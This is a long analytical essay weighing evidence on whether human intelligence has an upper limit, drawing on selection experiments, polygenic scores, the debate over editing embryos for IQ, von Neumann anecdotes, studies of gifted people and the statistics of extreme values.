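Growth is more complicated than oil content, but it has responded to selection in much the same way. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* examines chickens from a long selection experiment in Virginia. Variants already present in the original birds contributed substantially to the difference between the lines. The genomic regions where the researchers confirmed selection accounted for about 40 per cent of the response. This supports Hsu's idea that existing variants can take a population well beyond its original range.

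But meat chickens also show that continued gains can come with serious harm. Breeders selected them mainly for fast growth, and their weight kept rising even though their legs and hearts can't always support it. The birds are prone to lameness and heart failure as a result. Even if gene effects on intelligence kept adding up, the trade-offs raised by the ceiling view would remain a concern.

A breeding experiment with guppies is more relevant to the brain. Because a living guppy's brain can't be weighed, researchers let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in relative brain size by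 7.7 per cent in males and 9.0 per cent in females. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the difference was 15.4 per cent, and the large-brained lines had 11.9 per cent more neurons.

The larger brains brought some benefits. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, report that large-brained females did better than small-brained ones in a learning task. They were replying to Healy and Rowe, who doubted that the result showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, later found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males. But the benefits did not appear in every test. Brain size made no difference to the strategies that females used when the rewarded choice kept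 changing, and *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found a survival advantage only in females.

The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, as we would expect if a larger brain uses energy that the body needs for other things.

This is better evidence that brain size matters than a correlation in people, because the researchers changed brain size. But selection may also have changed other features of the brain, and those may have caused the better learning. The change in size was also modest. A 15.4 per cent difference in human brain volume would be about 1.6 SD, so the guppies provide little evidence about a brain twice the normal size.

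### The genes of a very tall man

Height, like intelligence, depends on thousands of genetic variants, but it is easier to measure, so researchers can study very tall people to check whether those variants still have the expected effects at the extreme. *Common DNA Variants Accurately Rank an Individual of Extreme Height* (Sexton, Ebbert and colleagues, 2018) is a study of Shawn Bradley, a former professional basketball player who is 2.29 metres tall and has no known medical condition.

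Sexton and colleagues put Bradley 8.6 SD above the average American man, using an SD of 6.05 centimetres. With an SD of 7 centimetres, he would be at about +7.5 SD. Even then, only about one person in 30 trillion would be that tall on a normal curve, so we wouldn't expect anyone ever to have reached his height. Either heights don't follow the normal curve this far out, or something unusual affected Bradley's growth.

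The researchers calculated a polygenic score for Bradley from 2,910 common variants and compared it with the scores of 1,020 other people. His was the highest, 4.2 SD above their average. His advantage was spread over many variants. When the researchers recalculated the scores using 750 of the variants chosen at random, he still came first at least three-quarters of the time.

GeneSmith has cited Bradley as an example of additive genetic effects producing an extreme trait, and the study fits that idea. If a genetic score explains 15 to 30 per cent of the variance in height, someone 7.5 to 8.6 SD taller than average should have a score about 3 to 5 SD above average, and Bradley's was in that range.

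But this particular score predicted height poorly. Among 407 of the other people, its correlation with height was only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. It also predicted that Bradley would be only about 1 centimetre taller than average. That prediction may be so small partly because of a mistake about units, since the largest effect Sexton and colleagues list for any variant is 0.19 millimetres, while Hill gives about 4 millimetres per copy for the strongest ones.

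Scores for height have since improved. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* describes one that explains 32 per cent of the variance in UK Biobank. Someone 4.2 SD above average on a score that accurate would be expected to be about 2.4 SD, or 17 centimetres, taller than average. Bradley is 52 centimetres taller than average, so most of his extra height would have to come from variants that the score missed, his environment, or something else.

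A larger study gives firmer evidence, though about less extreme people. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails* compared 1,214 people from the tallest and shortest 1.5 per cent of about 78,000. The tall people's average genetic score was as high as the researchers expected. The short people's average wasn't as low as expected, so other causes, perhaps including rare mutations, seem to have made some of them short. Severe intellectual disability shows a similar pattern to extreme shortness, while high intelligence, as far as anyone has tested it, follows the pattern seen in tall people.

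Neither study tests the large extrapolations. Bradley's score was extreme, but a few people in every 300,000 should have one at least as high, whereas the best type in the toy model would be at +33 SD.

### The argument over editing embryos

In 2025 a statistician at a pharmaceutical company posted on LessWrong a detailed criticism of GeneSmith and kman's estimates, objecting mainly to the claim that 500 edits could add about 50 IQ points. The statistician liked much of their article and was fairly optimistic about editing to prevent disease, where a few variants can make a large difference.

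One familiar objection was that a variant can be linked to IQ without improving anyone's brain. Suppose people with a certain variant dislike old buildings. Their children would be less likely to breathe in dust from lead paint, so they might score higher on IQ tests. Giving the variant to an embryo whose parents love old buildings would not help that child, although it might help that child's own children.

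Allowing for neighbouring variants, as GeneSmith and kman do, can't solve this problem, because the variant in the example really is responsible for the link. The statistician guessed that about two-thirds of the estimated effects would disappear if someone edited the variants.

GeneSmith thought the loss would be much smaller, about 18 per cent, but acknowledged that published estimates vary widely. In the family data described earlier, variants' direct effects on cognitive ability correlated at only 0.49 with the standard estimates. If the direct effects are about as large overall as the standard ones, edits chosen using the standard estimates would produce only about half the expected gain.

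The statistician also pointed out that we don't know whether effects add or multiply. Five variants that each add one point would raise an IQ of 100 to 105, and five that each multiply it by 1.01 would raise it to 105.1. No study could tell these apart. But 500 additive variants would raise it to 600, and 500 multiplicative ones to more than 14,000. The example is deliberately absurd, since an IQ of 14,000 is meaningless, but it shows that two models can make nearly identical predictions for everyone alive and still give very different ones for an edited person.

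When researchers estimate the effects of thousands of variants, the ones that look strongest do so partly because their estimates happen to be too high. GeneSmith and kman used a method that reduces estimates to allow for this, but the statistician thought it reduced them too little. After kman explained the method, the statistician admitted to having misunderstood part of it. A narrower complaint remained, that the method corrects for luck separately within each small region of DNA and not across the whole genome.

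A very large gain would be hard to verify even after it happened. Adding 85 IQ points to an average embryo would produce someone with an IQ of 185, a level that only about 60 people alive should reach if IQ follows a normal curve. GeneSmith accepted that tests could probably be validated only up to an IQ of 150 to 170, and that Bradley's case was not enough evidence that effects keep adding up. He suggested checking whether polygenic scores predict equally well for people with very high and very low scores, and looking at livestock, but he and kman had not yet done either.

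GeneSmith and kman arrived at the figure of 85 points after correcting their own work. A mistake in their code had made the effects look too large. They had also assumed that all of the variants' effects were direct, and now assumed that about 82 per cent were. Another reader calculated that these two problems had inflated the estimate by roughly 50 per cent, which would reduce 50 points to about 34.

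But their new estimate of 85 was higher than the original 50. After talking to an embryo-selection company, GeneSmith and kman assumed they could use a more accurate predictor of IQ, which more than made up for the corrections. GeneSmith conceded that the predictor was unpublished, so outsiders couldn't evaluate it. It would be reasonable to give the new estimate less weight than the original, which at least came from public data.

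The statistician still expected editing to work eventually, because the first edited people would show which variants really matter. Chickens are a precedent, but they have had about 100 generations since 1950, compared with two or three for humans. It would also take years for edited children to be old enough to test properly.

### Ancient DNA

In the same discussion, GeneSmith claimed that average IQ in Europe had risen from about 70 to about 100 over the last 9,000 years, as measured in a modern environment. He based this on work by David Reich's group at Harvard, which studies DNA from ancient skeletons. Researchers can calculate a polygenic score for someone who died thousands of years ago and compare it with the scores of people today.

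A rise of 30 IQ points is 2 SD of IQ, but the graph he cited was in SDs of a polygenic score, each of which corresponds to far fewer IQ points. The best score in the studies described earlier explained 10.6 per cent of the variance in test scores, so one SD of that score corresponds to about 5 IQ points, and a rise of 2 SD would predict an increase of about 10. Another participant remembered the shift as about 1 SD, mostly around the time when farming spread, which would predict an increase of about 5 points.

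The true genetic change could be larger, because selection may also have acted on variants outside the score. It could also be smaller, because the score comes from modern people, and some of its variants may be linked to success at school today without having made anyone better at thinking 9,000 years ago. Farmers and later herders also moved into Europe in large numbers during this period, so researchers have to separate the effects of selection from those of migration. Selection might also have favoured the same variants for some other reason, such as better health.

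Even a real rise of 30 points would not show that gene effects keep adding up beyond the present range, because an average of 70 is well within it. But if selection was still making these variants more common a few thousand years ago, that is stronger evidence against the argument that evolution has already made every easy improvement.

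## Prodigies and other exceptional people

Nobody has bred or genetically edited people for higher intelligence, so the most able people we can study were all born and raised in the ordinary way. Much of the evidence about them is anecdotal, and writers often treat child prodigies, high scorers and eminent adults as one group.

A child prodigy does something difficult, such as playing chess or the violin, about as well as an adult professional, usually before about age ten. A high scorer ranks near the top of their age group on a test. An eminent adult has done work that others in the field consider important. The physicist Luis Alvarez scored too low as a boy to join the best-known American study of gifted children, but later won a Nobel Prize. Von Neumann was an eminent adult and, by most accounts, a prodigy, but he has no known test score.

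Extreme scores are so rare that most eminent people would not have them, even if people with such scores were much more likely than others to become eminent. About 2.1 per cent of people are between +2 and +3 SD, while only one in 31,600 is above +4 SD. If each person in the higher group were 100 times as likely to become eminent, the lower group would still produce nearly seven times as many eminent people.

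### What von Neumann's colleagues said

Blair printed the earliest known version of Bethe's remark in LIFE on 25 February 1957, 17 days after von Neumann's death. In it, Bethe had only "sometimes wondered" whether such a brain indicated a superior species. Bethe was more definite by 1992, when Norman Macrae's biography of von Neumann came out. *Biographies of Von Neumann. Was he a new species?* (Clark, 1997) quotes its dust jacket, where Bethe "always thought" that von Neumann "belonged to a new species, an Evolution beyond man". Hsu quotes a slightly different version, with "another species" instead of "a new species".

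Bethe may have become more certain over those 35 years, or he may have chosen stronger words because he was recommending a book. Either way, he was praising a colleague and gave no biological evidence.

Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, supposedly told his former student Herbert Anderson that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was than Anderson. In the version Hsu quotes, Fermi means faster at thinking. In another, he means faster at mental arithmetic, and says that von Neumann is ten times as fast as he is and that he is ten times as fast as Anderson.

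Anderson (1986), in *Metropolis, Monte Carlo, and the MANIAC*, does not mention the remark but describes how he and Fermi raced each other at calculation. Fermi used a hand-cranked calculator and always beat Anderson, who used a slide rule. Then Anderson bought a better machine, and Fermi could not keep up until he bought one too. Fermi cared so much about calculating speed that he could easily have meant arithmetic, which would make the remark much weaker evidence about von Neumann's intelligence in general.

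Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics who was a year ahead of von Neumann at school, also knew Einstein, Heisenberg and Dirac. He wrote that none of them had a mind as "quick and acute" as von Neumann's, and that nobody disputed this when he said it in front of them. *John von Neumann Shot Lightning From His Arse*, a sceptical essay in The Intrinsic Perspective on the legends about von Neumann, includes Wigner's less often quoted judgement that Einstein understood things more deeply than von Neumann and had a "more penetrating and more original" mind.

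Wigner published his recollections in 1992, but Blair had reported a similar contrast in 1957. A colleague of Einstein and von Neumann at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton said that Einstein would think about something for years, while von Neumann either solved a problem immediately or not at all. Von Neumann seems to have been exceptionally fast without being the best at everything. A person with his speed and Einstein's originality might surpass both men, unless having more of one of these traits means having less of the other.

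The colleague's description is also a reason to be cautious about the best stories. In one, scientists at the RAND Corporation asked von Neumann to design a new computer for a problem that seemed too hard for any existing machine. They explained the problem for two hours, and he then solved it with a pad of paper. If he often failed to solve a problem at once and lost interest, those occasions would have made duller stories that few people repeated.

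The most famous claim about von Neumann's memory comes from Herman Goldstine, who worked with him on early computers. In *The computer from Pascal to von Neumann*, Goldstine (1972) claimed that von Neumann could read a book once and quote it word for word years later. Goldstine tested him by asking how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and von Neumann recited it until Goldstine stopped him after 10 or 15 minutes. The first chapter has only about 1,000 words, so von Neumann had probably reached the second.

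This feat shows only that von Neumann knew the opening of one famous novel by heart. Goldstine could not tell how many times von Neumann had read it or whether he had tried to memorize it. Von Neumann's memory was also uneven. Blair reports that he could rarely remember anyone's name, and that he bowed when introducing guests at his parties to hide that he wasn't using their names.

### Stories about his childhood

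Blair wrote that von Neumann could divide one eight-digit number by another in his head at the age of 6. By 8 he had supposedly mastered college calculus and could memorise a column of a telephone book on sight.

Blair printed the story about division in 1957. The Intrinsic Perspective rejects the story and wrongly traces its origin to a popular book from 2007, whose author had probably misremembered a line in Macrae's biography. That line was about von Neumann multiplying as an adult, and Macrae himself called the claim "half wrong".

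That doesn't make it true. Blair gave no source for it and was writing more than 47 years after von Neumann turned 6, in 1909. Blair also got facts wrong that were easier to check. He gave von Neumann's age at death as 54 when it was 53, and said von Neumann wrote his book on quantum mechanics at 23, although it came out in 1932, when he was 28.

There is better evidence that von Neumann was a prodigy. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that Wigner, who knew him at school, remembered him having "an astonishing grasp of advanced mathematics" by the age of 12. Von Neumann also wrote his first mathematical paper at 17 or 18, although he had a co-author, his tutor Michael Fekete. The paper is evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory.

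### Tutors and brothers

The Intrinsic Perspective argues that von Neumann's education explains much of his success. Governesses and tutors taught him at home until he was 10. His school's mathematics teacher, László Rátz, then tutored him and arranged lessons with a series of university mathematicians. At long family meals, his father expected everyone to present a subject that had interested them that day. Wigner attributed the success of his generation of Jewish Hungarians partly to Budapest's schools, and more to being forced to emigrate. He did not believe that superior genes explained it.

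Von Neumann's two younger brothers grew up in the same home and joined the same family meals, but neither became a famous mathematician. This suggests that the home was not enough by itself. Their outcomes also fit ordinary inheritance. Given the usual correlation between siblings' IQ scores, we would expect the brothers of someone at +6 SD to average about +2.8 SD, a very high level that millions of people nonetheless reach.

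The brothers' education was not identical, however. Von Neumann had extra tutoring in mathematics, much of it because Rátz had noticed how good he was. In a twin study, the benefits of that tutoring would count as partly genetic. We cannot tell from one life how much he would have achieved without it.

Fame can exaggerate ability too. Most computers today have the von Neumann architecture, in which the program and the data share one memory. John Mauchly, who helped build the early computer ENIAC, complained that he and his partner Presper Eckert had already worked out the design. Von Neumann wrote it up in his own terms, and Goldstine circulated the report with only von Neumann's name on it. But Anderson gives most of the credit for the idea to von Neumann and his collaborators.

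### A mathematician without tutors

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) had far less help. He grew up poor in southern India. At about 15 he got a book that listed roughly 5,000 mathematical results, most with little or no proof. He worked through it alone and began finding new results. He then failed his college examinations because he neglected every subject except mathematics.

In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, Ramanujan sent some of his results to G. H. Hardy, a leading mathematician at Cambridge. Hardy recognised some of them, proved others with difficulty, and had never seen anything like the rest. He brought Ramanujan to England, where they worked together for several years.

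Ramanujan's case shows that a person can become an exceptional mathematician without expert tutors, but also that lacking them can be a serious handicap. He spent years rediscovering results that European mathematicians already knew, and some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong. He had written to two other Cambridge mathematicians before Hardy, and neither had helped. If Hardy had not helped either, hardly anyone would have heard of Ramanujan, and there could have been equally able people whose letters nobody answered.

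### Estimating the IQs of the dead

In 1926 the psychologist Catharine Cox published estimated IQs for 301 eminent people born between 1450 and 1850. She collected what biographers had recorded about their early lives, such as when they learned to read, what they wrote as children and how they did at school. She and two other psychologists then each estimated two IQs for every person, one for childhood and one for early adulthood.

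These estimates use the older definition of IQ, based on mental age. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who started learning Greek at 3, got a childhood IQ of 190, which would mean that at 6 he performed like an average child of about eleven and a half. Goethe got 185 and Newton 130, while Copernicus and the physicist Michael Faraday got only 105.

Faraday's low estimate reflects the lack of evidence about his childhood more than his ability. He was a blacksmith's son with little schooling, so biographers had little to record, and the psychologists tended to give low estimates when they had little information. Cox tried to correct for this, which raised the average childhood IQ from about 135 to about 155. The size of the correction gives some idea of how uncertain the figures are.

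Detailed records can also mislead, because biographers usually write about someone's childhood after that person has become famous, and families remember the impressive parts. If Cox had worked a few decades later and included von Neumann, she would probably have used the story about dividing eight-digit numbers. The psychologists also knew whose childhood they were judging, so using their estimates as evidence that geniuses have high IQs is circular.

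Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not show how Mill ranked among other people. On the modern scale, 190 is about 1 in 1 billion, or roughly one person in the world when Mill was born. But his figure describes how early he learned things, and his father had taught him intensively from the age of 3, so it cannot show how far his adult ability was above everyone else's.

### The Nobel laureates Terman missed

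Studies that follow children into adulthood avoid the hindsight of biographers, who already know what their subjects achieved. In 1921 Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began a study of about 1,500 Californian children, nearly all with IQs of at least 135. Teachers suggested their brightest pupils, and Terman's assistants tested them.

As a group, the children grew up to be unusually successful, but none won a Nobel Prize. Alvarez and William Shockley, whom Terman's team had tested as boys and turned down, both won the physics prize. Shockley also wrote the 1957 study of productivity in laboratories.

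Even if the IQ test was very informative, we would expect no Nobel laureates in science among Terman's 1,500 children, so the lack of them doesn't prove that IQ tests are useless for finding great scientists, as people sometimes think. Suppose one American in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science, and each of Terman's children was 50 times as likely as other people to win one. The expected number of winners in the group is then only 0.075, which gives a 93 per cent chance of having none.

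The two rejected boys show only that someone can win a Nobel Prize after scoring below a very high cutoff as a child. Their scores may also have been too low because of bad luck on the day, or because the test relied heavily on verbal ability and they were better at mathematics.

In 1968 Terman's colleague Melita Oden compared the 100 most successful men in the group with the 100 least successful. The most successful had averaged an IQ of 157 as children, and the least successful 150. The gap is small partly because everyone in the group had been selected for a high IQ. Other differences, such as ambition and family background, had more influence on who did best.

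### Roe's eminent scientists

For her 1952 book *The Making of a Scientist*, the psychologist Anne Roe interviewed and tested 64 American scientists who were already eminent. She chose them using the opinions of other scientists in their fields, although Hsu calls them randomly selected. According to Hsu, they included the chemist Linus Pauling, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and Alvarez, who had missed the cutoff for Terman's study.

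Roe gave eminent scientists an especially difficult test because ordinary ones would have been too easy. Their median scores, converted to IQs, were 166 for verbal, 154 for mathematical and 137 for spatial ability. Hsu describes the verbal and mathematical scores as around four standard deviations above the mean, and concludes that eminent scientists score far above even other research scientists.

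The scientists were very able, but the exact figures are hard to believe. A verbal IQ of 166 is 4.4 SD above the mean, a level that about 1 person in 185,000 reaches. In 1950 the United States had roughly 60 million people between the ages of 30 and 60, so only about 300 of them should have scored that high. Half of Roe's scientists did, which would mean that 32 of those 300 people were in her study. The conversion to IQs probably made the scores too high, and Roe warned that it depended on assumptions she hadn't checked.

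Another problem with the mathematics figure is that Roe left out the physicists, because the test was too easy for them. One scientist had a verbal score equivalent to an IQ of 121, which about one person in 12 reaches, so eminence did not require an extremely high score on every kind of test.

Roe's study also had no comparison group of equally able people who never became eminent, so it can show that eminent scientists usually score highly but not how likely a high scorer is to become eminent.

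### Differences within the top 1 per cent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is better evidence about this, because its researchers tested children and then followed them into middle age. Its results are evidence against the view, which some people hold, that extra ability above a certain level, perhaps an IQ of 120 or 130, makes no further difference to what a person achieves.

Hsu describes a comparison of the highest- and lowest-scoring groups among participants roughly in the top 1 per cent. The highest-scoring group was more likely to earn a doctorate, publish scientific or literary work, get a patent or win tenure at a research university. Hsu places everyone in that group at the 1 in 10,000 level or above. That can't be right if the groups are quarters of the top 1 per cent, as his label "Q4" suggests, because the highest quarter would begin at about 1 in 400.

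The researchers also studied 320 people who had scored at about the 1 in 10,000 level before age 13. In 2013 Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported that 44 per cent of them had earned doctorates by about age 38, compared with about 25 per cent of the top 1 per cent as a whole and about 2 per cent of the American population. Twenty-four of the 320, or 7.5 per cent, had tenure at a research university.

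Ability is probably not the only cause of these differences. A very high score at 12 could get a child into special summer courses and impress teachers and universities, and the highest scorers may also have been the keenest on mathematics. More than half of the 320 had no doctorate, and many had successful careers of other kinds. The study supports Hsu's view that ability still matters within the top 1 per cent, but it also shows that very high ability often doesn't lead to eminence in research.

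A sample of only 320 people at the 1 in 10,000 level can't show much about anyone as rare as von Neumann. On a normal curve, only about one in 100,000 people at that level would reach +6 SD, so the sample would probably include nobody that far out.

### How far practice can go

Practice is the main alternative to an exceptional brain as an explanation for exceptional ability. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a university student with an ordinary memory who practised recalling strings of digits. A researcher read him random digits at one per second, and he tried to repeat them in order. The next string was one digit longer if he succeeded and one digit shorter if he failed.

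At first he could recall about 7 digits, which is normal. After more than 230 hours of practice over about 20 months, he could recall about 80. Anyone who met him only at the end might have thought he was born with an extraordinary memory.

The student was a keen runner, and he had learned to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492, for example, as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. He turned groups that made no sense as times into ages or dates. He then arranged the groups into larger groups so that he could recall them in the right order.

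When the researchers tested him on letters instead of digits, his span fell back to about six. He had learned a method that worked only for digits, and his short-term memory had not grown.

This makes some of the von Neumann stories less remarkable, because people can learn to memorise a column of telephone numbers or do mental arithmetic. The student's gain of more than 70 digits also shows that inferring a person's general ability from one spectacular feat can be misleading. But no training study has produced the ability to solve problems that nobody has seen before, which is very different from practising a known task.

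Practice also explains less about who becomes an expert than some of its supporters have claimed. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined many studies and found that practice explained about 26 per cent of the differences in performance in games, 21 per cent in music and 4 per cent in education. In chess, a 2007 study by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found that one player had become a master after about 3,000 hours of practice while another had needed more than 23,000. Able people may also practise more because they enjoy it or improve quickly, so the share that practice explains may partly reflect ability.

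### Working memory in prodigies

In 2012 Joanne Ruthsatz and Jourdan Urbach tested eight prodigies, most of them musicians. Their IQs averaged 128 and ranged from 108 to 147. About three people in ten have an IQ of 108 or more, so a child can be a prodigy with a fairly ordinary overall score.

Their working memory was much more unusual. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it, for example when repeating a list of numbers in reverse order. All eight were in the top 1 per cent. If working memory had nothing to do with being a prodigy, the chance of all eight scoring that high would be one in 10¹⁶.

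A later study of 18 prodigies also found very high working memory on average, but suggested that IQ varies with the field in which they excel. Those in mathematics had an average IQ of about 140, those in music 129 and those in art 108. A child can therefore be an outstanding artist without being an exceptional reasoner, so not all prodigies are evidence about how high g can go.

These groups are very small, and the researchers found many of the children through publicity or personal contacts. The studies also can't easily separate the causes of a prodigy's skill from its effects. A child who has played long pieces of music from memory for years has often practiced holding sequences in mind. The student with the running times shows that such practice can raise a score without improving memory in general. Practice with music is less likely to explain high scores on several different memory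 tasks, though, and a very good working memory would help a child learn music in the first place.

### The brains of famous people

If Bethe was right that von Neumann had a new kind of brain, anatomists might hope to find similar brains in other exceptional people. They have weighed and preserved the brains of famous people since the nineteenth century. A man's brain typically weighs around 1,350 to 1,400 grams.

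| Person | Known for | Brain weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan Turgenev | Novels | 2,012 g |
| Carl Friedrich Gauss | Mathematics | 1,492 g |
| Walt Whitman | Poetry | 1,282 g |
| Albert Einstein | Physics | 1,230 g |
| Anatole France | Novels | 1,017 g |

Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed almost twice as much as Anatole France's, although both were celebrated novelists. Some of the variation in exceptional people's brain weights comes from age, body size, illness and how anatomists prepared the brains. Brains shrink in old age, and France died at 80 and Einstein at 76. Even without these factors, we would expect exceptional people's brains to vary widely in size, because brain volume is only weakly related to ability.

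Einstein's brain was not large, so researchers looked for other peculiarities. In 1985 Marian Diamond and colleagues compared samples from four areas of his brain with samples from 11 other men. In one area, Einstein had more glial cells per neuron. These cells support and protect neurons. In 1999 Sandra Witelson and colleagues reported that his parietal lobes, which are involved in spatial and mathematical thinking, were about 15 per cent wider than those of 35 other men. Others have since described unusual folds in his frontal lobes.

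Every brain is unusual in some way, so a researcher who compares one brain with others on enough features will almost certainly find something unusual. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 30 independent comparisons have a 79 per cent chance of producing at least one. The researchers also knew that the brain was Einstein's, so once they found an unusual feature, they could easily connect it to his physics. If he had been a composer, they could have looked for an explanation in the areas involved in hearing.

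A better test would be to predict a feature and then look for it in the brains of many exceptional mathematicians and other people, without knowing which were which. Nobody has enough preserved brains to do this well. The existing ones show no obvious sign of a new design, but a brain's weight and folds reveal very little about how its billions of neurons connect, so researchers could easily miss an important difference.

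The labels on preserved brains have also been unreliable. In the 1990s, researchers in Göttingen scanned a brain they thought was Gauss's. In 2013 the neuroscientist Renate Schweizer noticed that it did not match drawings of Gauss's brain made soon after his death. Someone had put his brain in the wrong jar, probably in the nineteenth century, and the researchers had scanned the brain of Conrad Heinrich Fuchs, a physician who died in the same year as Gauss.

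## Whether the top of the human range looks like a ceiling

If the most able people are near the limit of what a human brain can do, their abilities should bunch together just below that limit, and their high ability should come with some disadvantage, perhaps poorer health or fewer children. Researchers can test both predictions with data on groups, without relying on stories about individual geniuses.

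### How far out the best person should be

Suppose ability follows a normal curve with no upper limit. The best person in a larger population will usually be better than the best in a smaller one, but only slightly, because each further SD excludes a larger share of the people who remain. About one in seven people above +1 SD are also above +2 SD, but only about one in 770 people above +6 SD are also above +7 SD.

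*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online statistics guide, puts the best of 10 billion people at about 6.4 SD above the mean, on average. The table gives similar estimates for other populations.

| Number of people | Best person, on average | As an IQ | Average lead over the second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | +4.9 SD | 173 | 3.0 points |
| 1 billion | +6.1 SD | 191 | 2.4 points |
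| 10 billion | +6.4 SD | 197 | 2.3 points |
| 100 billion | +6.8 SD | 202 | 2.2 points |
| 10 trillion | +7.4 SD | 211 | 2.0 points |

(One person in a billion is above +6.0 SD, and one in 100 billion is above +6.7 SD. The best person averages slightly more than this because the winner is occasionally far above the line.)

Increasing the population from 1 billion to 100 billion raises the ability of the best person by only about 0.7 SD, or 10 IQ points. We therefore shouldn't expect to find anyone far beyond von Neumann, whichever of the three views is right.

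The last column is also a problem for Cannell's argument that nobody has been many times better than von Neumann. Even with no ceiling, the most able people would seem to bunch together. About 100 people would have been above +6 SD, and the best person who ever lived would typically be only about two IQ points ahead of the second best, which is less than the error in an ordinary IQ test. A limit at +6.5 SD would have held back about four people in all of history, and a limit at +33 SD would have held back nobody.

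A much lower limit would be easier to notice. If nobody could get beyond +4.5 SD, about 27,000 people alive today would be less able than the normal curve predicts.

### Who had a chance to be noticed

Most people who have ever lived had little or no schooling. Suppose only a billion had enough to become known for their thinking. The most able of them would still be at +6.1 SD on average, but the chance that any of them was above +7 SD would be about 1 in 780, compared with 1 in 8 for all 100 billion.

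Many more people have gone to school since von Neumann's time. If he was the best of the first billion and another four billion have followed, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of them was better. But the best of five billion people would be only about four IQ points above the best of one billion, so someone who surpassed him could easily have gone unrecognised.

The most able person is also unlikely to be the most celebrated. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that when two traits are imperfectly correlated, the same person is less likely to be best at both as the group gets larger. If ability and scientific achievement correlated at 0.6, the most accomplished of a billion people would average only +3.7 SD in ability, a level that more than 100,000 others would exceed.

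### What a ceiling would look like

If we gave two large populations a test of 250 problems that get steadily harder, and ability levelled off in only one of them, that ceiling would show up in the raw scores.

| People at or above this level | Problems solved, no ceiling | Problems solved, with a ceiling | IQ in both populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 6 | 120 | 118 | 115 |
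| 1 in 44 | 140 | 131 | 130 |
| 1 in 740 | 160 | 138 | 145 |
| 1 in 31,600 | 180 | 140 | 160 |

In the second population, the last two rows differ by only two problems but still by 15 IQ points. Test-makers assign IQs by rank, so they would turn both sets of raw scores into the same normal curve, hiding the ceiling.

The test also has to be hard enough. If it had only 140 problems, the first population's scores would bunch at the top too, because the most able people would run out of problems. Even on a longer test, scores could bunch if the problems suddenly became much harder after the 130th. To be confident that a ceiling came from people's brains and not from the test, researchers would want to see it on several very different tests.

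Nobody seems to have done this for general ability. Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected in a Normal Distribution?*, looked for an excess of high scorers in 10 large, representative datasets. Most contained about as many gifted people as a normal curve predicts, or fewer. We would expect a shortage if ability had a ceiling, but also if the tests were too easy or the scores had already been fitted to a normal curve.

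Other researchers have claimed the opposite. A graph accompanying an online copy of a paper by the British psychologist Burt shows far more people with very high IQs than the normal curve predicts. But many researchers distrust his data, and some think he invented part of it.

The IQ scores from Terman's study (see the previous section) are more useful because they used the older definition based on mental age, which doesn't force scores into a normal curve. Keating (1975) calculated that on a normal curve, children above 140 should have averaged 145, but Terman's group averaged 151. Terman also found fewer children than the curve predicted. His team probably missed many children just above 140, which would explain both results without a real excess of extremely able children. Either way, the scores don't bunch just above the cutoff.

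Norway tested nearly all of its young men for military service. *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) used the scores of 272,351 of them, which were close to a normal curve. But the armed forces released the scores only in nine broad categories, and the top one included everyone above the 96th percentile. On a normal curve, about nine of the men in the sample should be above +4 SD, and they are grouped with about 11,000 others.

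### Chess and other contests

Chess ratings have a big advantage over IQ because they depend on who beats whom. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points against them, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. AI Impacts puts the range from beginner to world champion at about 800 to 2,800, which is roughly five of these 400-point steps. Human champions haven't reached the limit of chess skill, since the best computer programs are now much stronger than any person.

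A ceiling would make the best chess players weaker than we would expect from the size of the group. *Expected k highest value from n Gaussian draws* (2023) describes how a study by Bilalić used this kind of comparison to ask whether the gap between the top men and top women in chess comes from the difference in their numbers. The same method could test for a ceiling. Suppose 100,000 players have an average rating of 1,500 and an SD of 300. On a normal curve, the best should be rated about 2,815 and the hundredth best about 2,430. If the best was rated only 2,500, something would be limiting the top players.

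The pattern seems to be the reverse. According to *Extremes, Outliers, and GOATs*, chess ratings and running speeds fit a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail than a normal one, so the best players are much better than a normal curve would predict. But chess skill is not general intelligence. People who are bad at chess often give it up, and the best players have practised for thousands of hours, which could produce a long tail even if talent had a ceiling.

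The Putnam mathematics competition also leaves room above its high scorers, since the entrant who scored 100 in AI Impacts' example was 20 points short of full marks. But one contest can't show whether the best mathematicians are near a limit.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, a long-running study of intellectually talented children, provides some evidence against a low ceiling (Vanderbilt University, 2014). Its highest scorers went on to achieve more than others in the top 1 per cent, so the test they took as children still detected useful differences at around the 1 in 10,000 level. The results don't rule out a ceiling well above that level.

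### Why achievement is so uneven

Achievements can differ far more than chess ratings do. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people* that the top 0.5 per cent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of their total value. Among authors on the New York Times bestseller list, the top 1 per cent stay on it more than 25 times as long as the median author.

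Higher sales don't show that these authors are 25 times as able, because a book that sells well gets more reviews and better places in shops, which help it sell even more. Daniel and Todd also ask how much of the difference comes from practice and other causes besides talent.

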